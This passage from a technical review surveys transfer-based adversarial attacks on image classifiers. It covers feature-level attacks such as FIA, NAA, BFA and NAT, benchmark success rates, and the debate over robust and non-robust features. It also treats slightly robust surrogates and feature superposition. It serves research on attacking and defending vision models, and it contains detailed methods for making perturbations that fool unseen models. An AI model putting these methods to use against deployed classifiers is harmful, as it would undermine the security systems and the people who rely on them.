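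Computed exactly, these contributions add up to the model's output, provided the output for the black image is close to zero. The exact calculation needs a separate gradient for every neuron, or nearly a million gradient computations at each point on the path. NAA uses a cheaper approximation:

A_j ≈ (y_j − y′_j) × (average gradient of the output with respect to y_j)

Here y_j is the neuron's activation on the image and y′_j is its activation on the black image. This needs only one gradient computation per point.

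The approximation replaces the average of a product with the product of two averages. One factor depends on the layers before the neuron and the other on the layers after it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues assume that the two factors are uncorrelated along the path because they come from separate parts of the network, but this is doubtful, since both parts process the same gradually brightening image. If both factors were 1 at one point and 3 at the next, the average product would be 5, but the product of the averages would be 4.

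NAA is similar to FIA, although it is derived differently. It computes the average gradients once, along the clean image's path, and then changes the pixels to lower the total contribution. In its basic form, which treats positive and negative contributions alike, the loss is FIA's loss plus a constant, except that the weights come from dimmed copies of the image instead of masked ones. NAA can also weight positive and negative contributions differently.

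In the paper's tests with an Inception-v3 surrogate, NAA beat FIA by an average of 3.5 percentage points on three undefended networks and 12 points on five adversarially trained ones. *DANAA* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the straight path from a black image to the input image with a curved, adversarial one to estimate each neuron's importance more accurately.

### Changing the weights and the space

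FIA and NAA compute their weights from versions of the clean image, while the Blackbox Feature-driven Attack (BFA) uses images from partway through an ordinary I-FGSM attack on the surrogate. Wang and colleagues write in their benchmark that this suppresses features specific to the surrogate and strengthens the ones that transfer. The reasoning is presumably that I-FGSM overfits, so it disrupts the surrogate's peculiar features first, and the features that still matter afterwards are more likely to be shared. A simpler possibility is that BFA's weights are more accurate because they come from images like those the attack will pass through. BFA also changes FIA's loss to separate features that support the correct class from those that oppose it.

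Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)* that earlier feature-level attacks have a different weakness. However many steps these attacks take in pixel space, they are essentially equivalent to a single step in feature space along the direction of feature importance. FIA's loss, for example, uses fixed weights, so it always pushes the activations the same way. If the surrogate begins to rely on a second feature once the first is weak, FIA will keep pushing mainly on the first.

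P2FA instead changes the activations several times, guided by feature importance, and then looks for pixels that produce the changed activations. The last step is necessary because the attacker has to submit an image. Some combinations of activations may not correspond to any image within the perturbation budget, and the attack can then only approximate them.

### One neuron or many?

An attacker can also train a generator, a network that produces a perturbation for any image in one pass. The LTP attack trains a generator to maximise the distance between clean and perturbed activations in a middle layer. Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, examined its effect on the 512 neurons in one layer of VGG-16. Here a "neuron" is a whole channel, meaning one filter's responses across the image. One neuron changed greatly and a handful changed moderately, but 424 (83%) were largely unaffected. The eight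 most disrupted neurons all responded to circular textures, and the perturbations contained circular patterns whatever the image showed.

Their remedy, Neuron Attack for Transferability (NAT), trains each generator to disrupt a single neuron. They first trained 512 generators for about 15 minutes each and tested them on another network, DenseNet-121. They then fully trained the 40 that transferred best. The table compares the top-ranked NAT generator with earlier generators. All used VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 10/255. The first three columns of figures give the share of predictions that changed on ImageNet models. The last gives the remaining accuracy of nine classifiers of birds, aircraft and cars, which averaged 90.8% on clean images.

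| Generator | What its loss acts on | 16 convolutional networks | 7 transformers | 18 hybrid or efficient models | Accuracy left on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | Final output | 59.2% | 16.0% | 27.2% | 69.8% |
| CDA | Final output | 60.9% | 17.9% | 34.2% | 70.7% |
| BIA | Whole layer | 64.8% | 18.9% | 32.7% | 50.9% |
| LTP | Whole layer | 71.5% | 15.5% | 35.4% | 50.1% |
| NAT | One neuron | 84.0% | 25.0% | 53.6% | 40.9% |

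Since each NAT generator attacks only one neuron, its advantage in this table can't come from spreading the disruption more widely. Part of it probably comes from selection. Nakka and Alahi chose the best of 512 patterns by testing them on a second network, while LTP gets only the pattern that its training happens to favour. (LTP also uses a second network, to choose the layer.)

NAT covers more neurons only when the attacker submits several versions of the same image. If the attacker can try ten versions, each from a different generator, and only one has to work, the success rate rises to 93.9% on convolutional networks and 44.9% on transformers. Nakka and Alahi didn't give the earlier methods ten generators each, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from attacking different neurons and how much from having more attempts.

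The individual results suggest that some patterns transfer widely but not universally. One of the 40 generators was the best on 23 of the 41 ImageNet models, and the best generator varied across the other 18.

### The benchmark results

Wang and colleagues ran the iterative feature-level attacks under their common settings, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table includes the random patch attack (RPA), which uses FIA's loss but masks patches of various sizes instead of individual pixels.

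| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| FIA | 71.2% | 40.2% | 12.6% | 41.1% |
| NAA | 61.6% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 40.3% |
| DANAA | 86.3% | 69.9% | 23.4% | 43.4% |
| RPA | 85.8% | 76.3% | 35.9% | 45.0% |
| P2FA | 97.9% | 84.0% | 43.7% | 43.9% |
| BFA | 94.1% | 84.8% | 52.7% | 44.6% |

The individual rates are safer to use than the averages printed beside them, because the two don't match. FIA's thirteen rates average 41.0%, but its printed average is 38.6%. BFA's rates average 71.1%, and its printed average is 71.6%.

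FIA is close to MI-FGSM on Inception-v3 and slightly worse on ViT. BFA more than doubles MI-FGSM's success rate on Inception-v3 and more than triples it on ViT, but the best transformation attack, OPS, is well ahead of BFA on both. On the adversarially trained model, none of the feature-level attacks in the table gains more than about four points over MI-FGSM, and most of the 40% success rate there is probably the model's ordinary error. FIA and NAA did much better against defended networks in their original papers, but those networks were early adversarially trained Inception models, which seem to have been easier to fool.

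FIA's small gain on Inception-v3 is hard to reconcile with its original results. In the original test, it beat MI-FGSM by 28 points with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, but in this benchmark it won by only 3 points with ResNet-50. Both tests used the same number of steps and budget, but the models and their published weights differed, and the benchmark's choice of layer may also have suited FIA badly. FIA's general approach is probably not at fault, because RPA changes little except the masks and reached 76.3%.

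NAA's benchmark result also calls for caution, because the attack fooled its own surrogate on only 84.7% of images, compared with 93.0% to 98.2% on the four surrogates in its original results. An attack that often fails on its surrogate probably has unsuitable settings. NAA does worse than FIA on both Inception-v3 and VGG-16 in Wang and colleagues' table, although they write that methods with better feature weights consistently outperform FIA.

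Disrupting features is much less useful in targeted attacks. BFA's targeted success rate was only 24.8% on the surrogate, 3.5% on Inception-v3 and 1.0% on ViT. Weakening the features of a cat makes "cat" less likely, but it doesn't determine which class replaces it.

The best targeted attack of this kind, clean feature mixup, randomly mixes activations from other, unperturbed images into the surrogate's layers while it optimises the perturbation. The perturbation has to work despite these added activations, much as it has to work despite resizing in the diverse inputs method. Its success rates were 46.9% on Inception-v3 and 21.6% on ViT, far above those of the logit attack. Feature space fine-tuning, which strengthens the target class's features and weakens the original class's, reached only 6.3% and 1.9%, so working inside the network isn't enough by itself.

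### Which layer to attack

Wang, Guo and colleagues found that attacking middle layers worked best. They suggest that early layers detect basic patterns and do not yet separate the classes, while late layers are too specific to one model. They attacked the third block of VGG-16 and the end of the second block of ResNet-152.

FIA's loss offers another explanation. If the chosen layer is the input, the loss is a fixed weighted sum of pixel values, so the attack pushes each pixel in the same direction at every step. This is equivalent to a single FGSM step along an averaged gradient. If the chosen layer is the final one, the only activation that affects the correct class's logit is the logit itself. Its gradient is always 1, so averaging changes nothing and the attack only lowers that logit.

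The choice of layer k therefore divides the surrogate's gradient into two parts. The attacker averages the part from the layers after k in advance and fixes it as the weights Δ, then recomputes the part from the layers before k at every step, using the current perturbed image. A middle layer could be the best compromise between fixing and recomputing the gradient even if its features were no more widely shared than those of other layers.

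The attacker also has to find this layer without access to the target. Wang, Guo and colleagues shortlisted several middle layers for each surrogate and chose among them by experiment. They also masked 30% of the pixels for undefended targets but 10% for defended ones. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is defended would have to guess, or tune the attack on a third model as Nakka and Alahi did. Published success rates may therefore be somewhat higher than a real attacker would achieve.

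### Shared features or smoother gradients?

If feature-level attacks worked only because they average gradients, an attacker could do just as well by averaging input gradients under the ordinary classification loss. Two attacks in the benchmark roughly do this. MaskBlock adds up the gradients from copies of the image with different blocks masked. MIG averages the gradients along a path to the image, as NAA does, but has no feature loss.

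MaskBlock and MIG both do better than their feature-level counterparts, FIA and NAA, on the two networks most unlike the surrogate. MaskBlock fooled Inception-v3 on 41.9% of images and ViT on 17.0%, against 40.2% and 12.6% for FIA. MIG's rates were 52.1% and 24.8%, against 38.2% and 19.5% for NAA. On these figures, the feature loss does not improve transfer.

RPA's results, however, suggest that attacking internal features can improve transfer. Like MaskBlock, RPA hides patches of the image, but it uses the gradients to weight internal features, and it fooled Inception-v3 on 76.3% of images and ViT on 35.9%. The two attacks use different masks, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference in their results is too large to dismiss. The comparison with MIG is also less clear than it looks, because TAIG, which also follows path-averaged gradients, did worse than MI-FGSM on VGG-16 (48.3%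 against 57.9%). The benchmark may have used poor settings for FIA and NAA, so RPA's results are probably better evidence of how much a feature loss can improve transfer.

The generators in Nakka and Alahi's table provide a cleaner test because each learns from many training images, whether its loss acts on the final output or on a middle layer. Averaging over images therefore can't easily explain a difference between them. On convolutional networks, the two whole-layer generators changed an average of 68% of predictions, compared with 60% for the two output-based ones. On transformers, both pairs averaged about 17%. We would expect this pattern if VGG-16's middle-layer features resemble those of other convolutional networks more than those of transformers.

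The difference was much larger on the bird, aircraft and car classifiers. Their average accuracy was 70% against the output-based generators and about 50% against the whole-layer generators. These targets have different classes from the surrogate, so pushing an image across one of the surrogate's class boundaries needn't change their predictions. But their early and middle layers may still respond to textures similar to those the surrogate responds to. This is the best evidence here that shared features contribute to transfer, although all nine targets were ResNets or close relatives, so the result may not extend to other architectures. The range of shared features may also be quite narrow, since the LTP generator worked mainly by disrupting neurons that respond to circular textures.

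## Do perturbations transfer because models learn the same predictive patterns?

If separately trained networks respond to the same textures, the data they learn from may be the reason. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that ordinary image collections contain faint patterns that predict the class well, even on new images, but mean nothing to people. Training pushes a network to use any pattern that lowers the loss, so independently trained networks tend to learn many of the same ones. A small perturbation can reverse such a pattern, which should fool every model that relies on the pattern.

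The evidence for this account is good when the two models are trained in the same way, but weaker when their architectures or training methods differ.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

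E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it remains correlated with the label after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each input:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if the second average is negative. The attacker can then make the feature point to the wrong class more often than the right one.

In an invented example, one strong pixel always equals the class label y, which is either 1 or −1. Each of 400 weak pixels averages 0.1y, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.2. The strong pixel is a robust feature because the attack only lowers its usefulness from 1 to 0.8. The sum of the weak pixels averages 40y with a standard deviation of 20, so its sign gives the right class 97.7% of the time. The attacker can shift that average from 40y to −40y, which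 makes the sign wrong 97.7% of the time. A person would struggle to see the pattern, because a single weak pixel gives the right class only 54% of the time.

Whether a feature is robust depends on the budget. If the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.05, the sum could fall only from 40 to 20, so it would still be a robust feature.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objects that Ilyas and colleagues' definition of non-robust features is empty, because for any robust feature one can construct a non-robust feature that has the same values on all real data and differs only on perturbed inputs. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition is too broad, since it also includes a useful robust feature mixed with a useless non-robust one, but they argue that their experiments rule out such cases.

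### Training a network on the wrong labels

The central experiment tests whether perturbations contain patterns that predict the class on clean images. For CIFAR-10, it has five steps:

1. Train a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way.
2. Choose a target class for each training image. In the random version, this is any class. In the permuted version, it is always the next class in the list, so every dog gets the target "frog".
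3. Perturb the image with 100 steps of targeted PGD so that the ResNet-50 assigns it to the target class. The ℓ2 budget is 0.5, or about 2/255 per colour value if spread evenly.
4. Relabel the perturbed image as the target class.
5. Train a new network on the relabelled images alone, then test it on clean images with their true labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. The researchers also ran the experiment on restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones.

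| Training set | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Permuted target classes | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs, so a network could score well on an unbalanced test set by recognising little besides dogs.

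In the permuted version, the new network never saw an ordinary frog labelled "frog". It could recognise clean frogs only if the perturbations added to the dogs contained something that real photographs of frogs also contain.

Every dog in this training set is labeled "frog", so a network could also learn to call clean dogs frogs. To measure how often the new network did this, Ilyas and colleagues shifted the labels of the test images in the same way. The network's accuracy was 16.2% on the shifted labels and 43.7% on the true ones, so it had relied more on the faint patterns than on the visible objects. As a control, they made the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, which should use few non-robust features. A new network trained on these images scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones.

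This greater reliance on faint patterns depends on the attack. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the new network scored 23.7% on the true labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones. If the predictions that missed the shifted labels had been spread evenly over the other nine classes, the network would have scored only about 7% on the true labels, so it had still learned something from the perturbations.

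### Two other explanations of the result

A targeted perturbation can also add a little of a robust feature. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can change it by 0.1. If the target classes are chosen at random and used as the new labels, the feature is unrelated to those labels before the attack. Afterward, its average is 0.1 higher among images labelled "cat" and 0.1 lower among those labelled "dog". A new network could learn from this slight difference, even though the attack has not changed the feature's sign on any image.

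In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this effect by training a linear classifier on only ten features, taken from a robust linear model. With random target classes, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. Goh compares this with 88%, but that result is for restricted ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. Robust features therefore account for at least 13.5 of the 53.3 percentage points above chance, or about a quarter. The true share could be larger, because a deep network might extract more from robust features than a linear model can.

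With permuted target classes, Goh's classifier scored only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Robust features mislead the network in that version, so they can't explain the network's 43.7% accuracy. The permuted experiment is therefore much better evidence for non-robust features than the one with random targets.

Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was copying the old one through distillation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the experiment also works when the new network has a different architecture, so it can't be copying weights. If it copies the old network's features instead, that fits their claim, because the new network would be accurate only if those features predicted the class on clean images. This reply seems right, but the experiment shows only that a second network can learn these patterns when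 nothing else predicts its labels correctly, while transfer requires that networks trained on ordinary images already use them.

### From learning to transfer

Ilyas and colleagues tested the link to transfer with five architectures. They trained each one on the permuted CIFAR-10 images made with the ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on clean images. They also trained each architecture normally and measured how often perturbations from the ResNet-50 fooled it. The architectures that learned more from the perturbed images were also fooled more often, and the same held for targeted attacks.

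The account predicts this result, but five architectures is a small sample. An architecture that resembles a ResNet-50 might do well on the first test and badly on the second for some other reason, such as processing fine detail in the same way.

Nakkiran changed the perturbations instead of the architecture. The attack fools one network f while keeping ten others right, by minimising

L(f, x, target class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, correct class)

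The ten networks are ResNet-18s, like f, but with different random initializations. The method is nearly the reverse of a signal-only perturbation, since it removes what the networks share and keeps what is specific to f. Nakkiran tested the perturbations on a newly trained ResNet-18 outside the group of ten, and also used them in the permuted experiment.

| Attack | Fools f | Fools a fresh network | New network's accuracy, true labels | New network's accuracy, shifted labels |
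|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations almost always fool f but rarely transfer, and a new network trained on them learns nothing about the true classes. Nakkiran concludes that ordinary PGD finds features, but that there are also many "bugs", perturbations that exploit quirks of a single network.

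Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. They add that Nakkiran's dataset fits the trend from their five architectures, since a new network trained on it learns nothing about clean images and its perturbations do not transfer. Nakkiran's result therefore supports their account of transfer. The low transfer rate is expected because the attack was designed not to transfer, but nothing in that design required the perturbations to be useless for learning about clean images.

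Nakkiran also built a dataset with no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% have the wrong label. A linear classifier can resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, where black is −1 and white is 1. A ResNet-18 that had memorised the wrong labels changed its prediction on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Overfitting can therefore make a network vulnerable even when the data contain no faint pattern for it to learn. Nakkiran did not report whether these perturbations transfer, but they should transfer less reliably if each network fits the wrong labels differently.

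### How many perturbations use shared patterns?

Ordinary attacks could produce mostly shared patterns, mostly bugs or a mixture. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated the proportions by training four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts. They measured how far each perturbation changed the copies' average output probabilities, then divided this by the typical difference in those probabilities between clean images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the copies' outputs hardly change, so the perturbation is a bug. A score of 1 means their outputs change as much as if the image had really changed class.

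The table gives the share of successful targeted perturbations that scored below 0.10 on CIFAR-10. The last column is for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

| Budget | Ordinary ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 trained with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
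| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Bugs are common when the budget is tiny and almost disappear at 8/255. This may be another reason why minimal perturbations transfer badly.

A score of 0.10 on this measure is only a tenth of a real change of class, so a perturbation can pass this threshold without fooling any of the copies. The score also depends on how other networks respond, which is nearly the definition of transfer, so it can't by itself show that shared patterns cause transfer.

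Crawford and colleagues therefore looked for differences between ordinary PGD perturbations and Nakkiran's kind that don't depend on other networks. They made both kinds with a budget of 16/255, then randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the perturbed images. The attacked network still chose the target class for 95.1% of the images with ordinary perturbations. For Nakkiran's kind, it chose the target class for only 3.9% and returned to the correct class for 85.7%. The network had been trained on images changed in the same ways, so it had learned to rely on patterns that survive those changes. This probably helps explain why attacks that transform the image at every step transfer so well.

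The researchers also plotted the attacked network's loss around a few examples. The loss changed sharply around bugs but was about as smooth around the other perturbations as around clean images. SAM reduced the number of bugs, but reversing the shared patterns still took an average change of 0.013 per colour value, the same as without SAM. It took 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. If these results hold more widely, flat regions and shared patterns may be parts of one explanation for transfer. An attack that looks for a flat maximum would avoid bugs and be left with patterns that other models also use. However, all the copies had the same architecture and training method, so the results provide little evidence about transfer from a convolutional network to a transformer.

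### Patterns that suit one kind of training

If the patterns come from the data, networks trained for different purposes might be expected to learn them too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested this with four kinds of training. One was ordinary supervised training on labels. The others used no labels:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image.
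- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches.
- Diffusion training teaches it to remove noise.

Li and colleagues (not the group behind *Feature Averaging*) used another of Ilyas and colleagues' datasets. Each example in it starts as a random image, which is perturbed until a supervised network's last internal layer responds as it would to a second image. The result gets the second image's label. If the supervised network is ordinary, the change is faint and the label depends on non-robust features. If it is adversarially trained, the change is visible and the label depends on robust features. After each kind of training, Li and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the trained network's internal features. They then divided its accuracy on clean images by the accuracy reached after training on natural images.

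On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the ratios were as follows:

| Training method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Contrastive | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Diffusion | 0.86 | 0.14 |

Non-robust features were somewhat useful to supervised networks but almost useless to networks trained in other ways. Li and colleagues conclude that these features are shortcuts suited to supervised training rather than real features.

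That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment's design favours it. An image in the non-robust dataset might show a truck with a faint pattern that makes a supervised network respond as it would to a frog. Training without labels rewards a network for representing the truck but does little to make it preserve the faint pattern. The linear classifier then has to predict "frog" from features that mainly describe a truck. Its failure shows that these methods don't pick out faint patterns added to an unrelated image, but the patterns may still predict the class on natural photographs.

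The group found that perturbations transferred well between three supervised architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3) but poorly between a supervised ResNet-50 and a contrastive one. Hwang and colleagues likewise found that transfer dropped greatly when networks with the same architecture were trained differently. These results fit the idea that perturbations transfer when two models have learned the same patterns, but count against the idea that the data alone determine those patterns.

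In another test by Li and colleagues, an attack on the contrastive loss reduced classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, whereas an attack on the classification loss reduced it to 0.8%. They present this as poor transfer between kinds of training, but much of the gap comes from what the attack maximises and would exist even if the models had learned identical patterns. Pushing the network's internal features away from those of the clean image, with no contrastive loss, reduced accuracy to 33.2%.

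Attempts to remove non-robust features from the data also suggest that training matters. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on a CIFAR-10 dataset built from a robust network's features. It classified 21.9% of images correctly under attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 0% for a network trained on the original images and 70.9% for an adversarially trained one. Crawford and colleagues found a similar gap and examined the perturbations that fooled such a network at 8/255. Only 9.6% of these scored below 0.10, so most were not bugs. The network seems to have built new non-robust features from images that were supposed to contain only robust ones.

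### Surrogates with a little robustness

If bugs stop perturbations from transferring, an attacker could try to remove the bugs from the surrogate. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tried this with very weak adversarial training. They used ten versions of ResNet-50, each trained on ImageNet to resist perturbations of a different size. This size, the robustness parameter, is an ℓ2 length between 0 (ordinary training) and 5.

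For each version, they made targeted perturbations for 1,000 images, each with a different random target class. The attack combined momentum, random resizing and a blurred gradient, and ran for 300 steps with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The table gives targeted success rates with the logit loss. CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with written descriptions, without ImageNet labels.

| Robustness parameter | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Mean of eight convolutional networks | ViT | CLIP |
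|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 43.6% | 43.2% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 73.1% | 72.6% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 55.0% | 57.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The best value was about 0.1 for every convolutional target. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over an ImageNet image, changes each colour value by less than a tenth of one step on the 0–255 scale, while the attack itself may change each value by up to 16 steps. A larger value worked better for transformers. Of the three in the table, 1 was the best for both ViT and CLIP.

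Jiang and Chen's best surrogate for attacking the transformer Swin-B fits this pattern, since it had learned to resist perturbations with an ℓ2 length of at most about 0.76.

Success fell again as the surrogate became more robust. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust surrogate doesn't use many of the non-robust features that ordinary targets use, so attacks on it don't change those features. The invented example with 400 weak pixels shows how this could produce a peak in success. Reversing the sum of those pixels takes a change of just over 0.1 per pixel. A surrogate trained to resist changes of 0.05 can still rely on the sum, but not on anything more fragile. One trained to resist changes of 0.2 can't rely on the sum either. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.2 is better off with the first surrogate, because its gradient still includes the sum and contains fewer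 distractions.

Against adversarially trained targets, attacks kept succeeding more often as the surrogate became more robust, while perturbations from the ordinary ResNet-50 hardly transferred. One would expect this if robust targets also do not rely on the fragile patterns.

### Do the networks share many features or only a few?

A perturbation could transfer because two networks share many internal features, or because they share a few that are especially easy to disrupt. To find out, Springer and colleagues perturbed one image until the surrogate's last internal layer responded as it did to a second image. They then gave the perturbed image and the second image to another network and computed the cosine between its two responses, averaged over 9,900 pairs. A high cosine means the perturbation had a similar effect on the other network's features.

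| Robustness parameter | VGG-16 | EfficientNet-B4 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

The cosines rise and fall with robustness, much like the attack success rates. The absolute values are less informative, because the table has no baseline for two unrelated images. CLIP's cosine of 0.53 with the ordinary surrogate may mean only that CLIP responds somewhat similarly to all photographs.

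Springer and colleagues infer that ordinary networks may have few features in common, even if they are all convolutional, while a slightly robust network shares features with every network they tested. Both can be true, because if a slightly robust surrogate uses patterns A, B and C, its perturbations can fool one target that relies on A and another that relies on C, even though the two targets share no patterns.

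However, the low cosines for the ordinary surrogate don't prove that its features are unusual. The attack may have changed those features through bugs in the surrogate. Another network could have the same features but not respond to the perturbation because it lacks those bugs.

Jiang and Chen found that slightly robust training also makes the surrogate's gradient much steadier, and a steadier gradient could improve transfer without any change in the features. A surrogate trained with SAM might help separate the two explanations. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, SAM removed many of the bugs but left the shared patterns as easy to reverse as before. If a SAM-trained surrogate transferred as well as a slightly robust one, removing the bugs would be enough to explain the gain. If it did worse, the choice of features would probably matter too.

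### Robust models attacking each other

Later tests with more strongly defended models support the idea that robust training changes which patterns models share. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of four small surrogates (three convolutional networks and one transformer). They used each surrogate to attack ordinary and adversarially trained versions of eight larger models, using MIG with a budget of 16/255. The table gives the larger models' remaining accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet images, so lower figures mean better transfer.

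| Surrogates | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained surrogates fool adversarially trained targets 35 percentage points more often than ordinary surrogates do. The targets' ordinary mistakes can't explain this difference, because both figures come from the same targets and images. On ordinary targets, the gain is only 6 points. Awad and colleagues describe adversarially trained models as better attackers in general, but Djilani and colleagues found that very robust surrogates did worse than ordinary ones against undefended targets. The two results are compatible if the advantage against ordinary targets disappears as surrogates become more robust, as it did for Springer and colleagues.

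*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports the same division. It compared which parts of the input different classifiers are sensitive to, and found that the similarity was consistently positive between robust classifiers, even those with different architectures, but close to zero whenever at least one of the two was an ordinary network. Plain PGD transferred well only within the robust group, where it did about as well as OPS, the best untargeted attack in the 2026 benchmark. One possible reason is that robust training rules out many of the patterns a classifier could learn, so robust classifiers are more likely to share the ones that remain.

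The near-zero similarity between ordinary networks is harder to reconcile with the claim that they learn the same patterns. Perhaps they share only a small part of the patterns they use, and plain PGD uses most of its perturbation budget on the rest. OPS transfers well between ordinary networks, so the shared part must be large enough for a better attack to exploit.

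## Does the way networks store features explain which attacks transfer?

Two networks can learn the same patterns and still store them differently. A layer represents each pattern, or feature, as a direction in the space of its activations. When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so some overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It causes interference, so activating one feature also changes the apparent strength of any feature that overlaps with it.

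If attacks exploit interference, they should transfer between networks whose features overlap in the same way. They do in small artificial networks, where researchers can measure every overlap. For ordinary image classifiers, almost all the evidence so far is about how attacks work within one network rather than how they transfer.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has three inputs, each giving evidence for one class, and must choose the class with the most evidence. It first compresses the inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ into two activations. Each input has its own direction of length 1 in this two-dimensional space, and the layer adds them up:

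h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃

The network then scores class j by taking the dot product of h with vⱼ:

vⱼ·h = xⱼ + Σ xᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

The first term is the real evidence for the class, and the sum over the other inputs is interference. If only one input is active, the right class always scores highest, because a direction overlaps with itself more than with any other.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) compares two models of this kind. Both have v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1). In model A, v₃ is (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the other two. In model B, v₃ is (0.71, −0.71), which overlaps with v₁ and partly opposes v₂. The table shows what happens when an attacker raises x₃ to 0.75 in the input (0, 1, 0), which belongs to class 2.

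| Model and input | Score for class 1 | Score for class 2 | Score for class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| A, perturbed | 0.53 | 1.53 | 1.46 |
| B, original | 0 | 1 | −0.71 |
| B, perturbed | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.04 |

Class 2 still has the most evidence after the change, but model B now predicts class 1, which has no evidence. Model A still gets the answer right. The perturbation fails to transfer even though the two models have the same inputs and number of dimensions, and agree whenever only one input is active.

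### What the best perturbation looks like

Stevinson and colleagues trained larger networks on the same kind of task. Each of k classes has one or more inputs between 0 and 1, most of them zero, and the correct class is the one whose inputs have the largest sum. An encoder matrix Wₑ compresses the inputs into m activations, with m smaller than k, and the network uses a vector w_c to compute each class c's score from those activations. The networks were more than 95% accurate. The researchers had defined the correct class themselves, so they could recompute it after each attack and count only the perturbations that changed the prediction but not the correct class.

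To find the best perturbation from class j to class k, start with the difference between the two scores, which is (w_k − w_j)·Wₑx. A perturbation δ adds

(w_k − w_j)·Wₑδ = δ·Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

For a given ℓ2 length, (w_k − w_j)ᵀWₑδ is largest when δ points along Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j). Each input therefore changes in proportion to the dot product of its direction with w_k − w_j, so inputs that belong to neither class also change if that dot product is nonzero.

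In model B, the best perturbation from class 2 to class 1 points along (1, −1, 1.41), so it changes the input for class 3 the most. Starting from (0, 1, 0), a perturbation of length 0.52 in this direction makes model B predict class 1 and model A predict class 3. The correct answer is still class 2, so the perturbation transfers to model A as an untargeted attack but not as a targeted one.

In the trained networks, PGD found perturbations that closely matched the predicted ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

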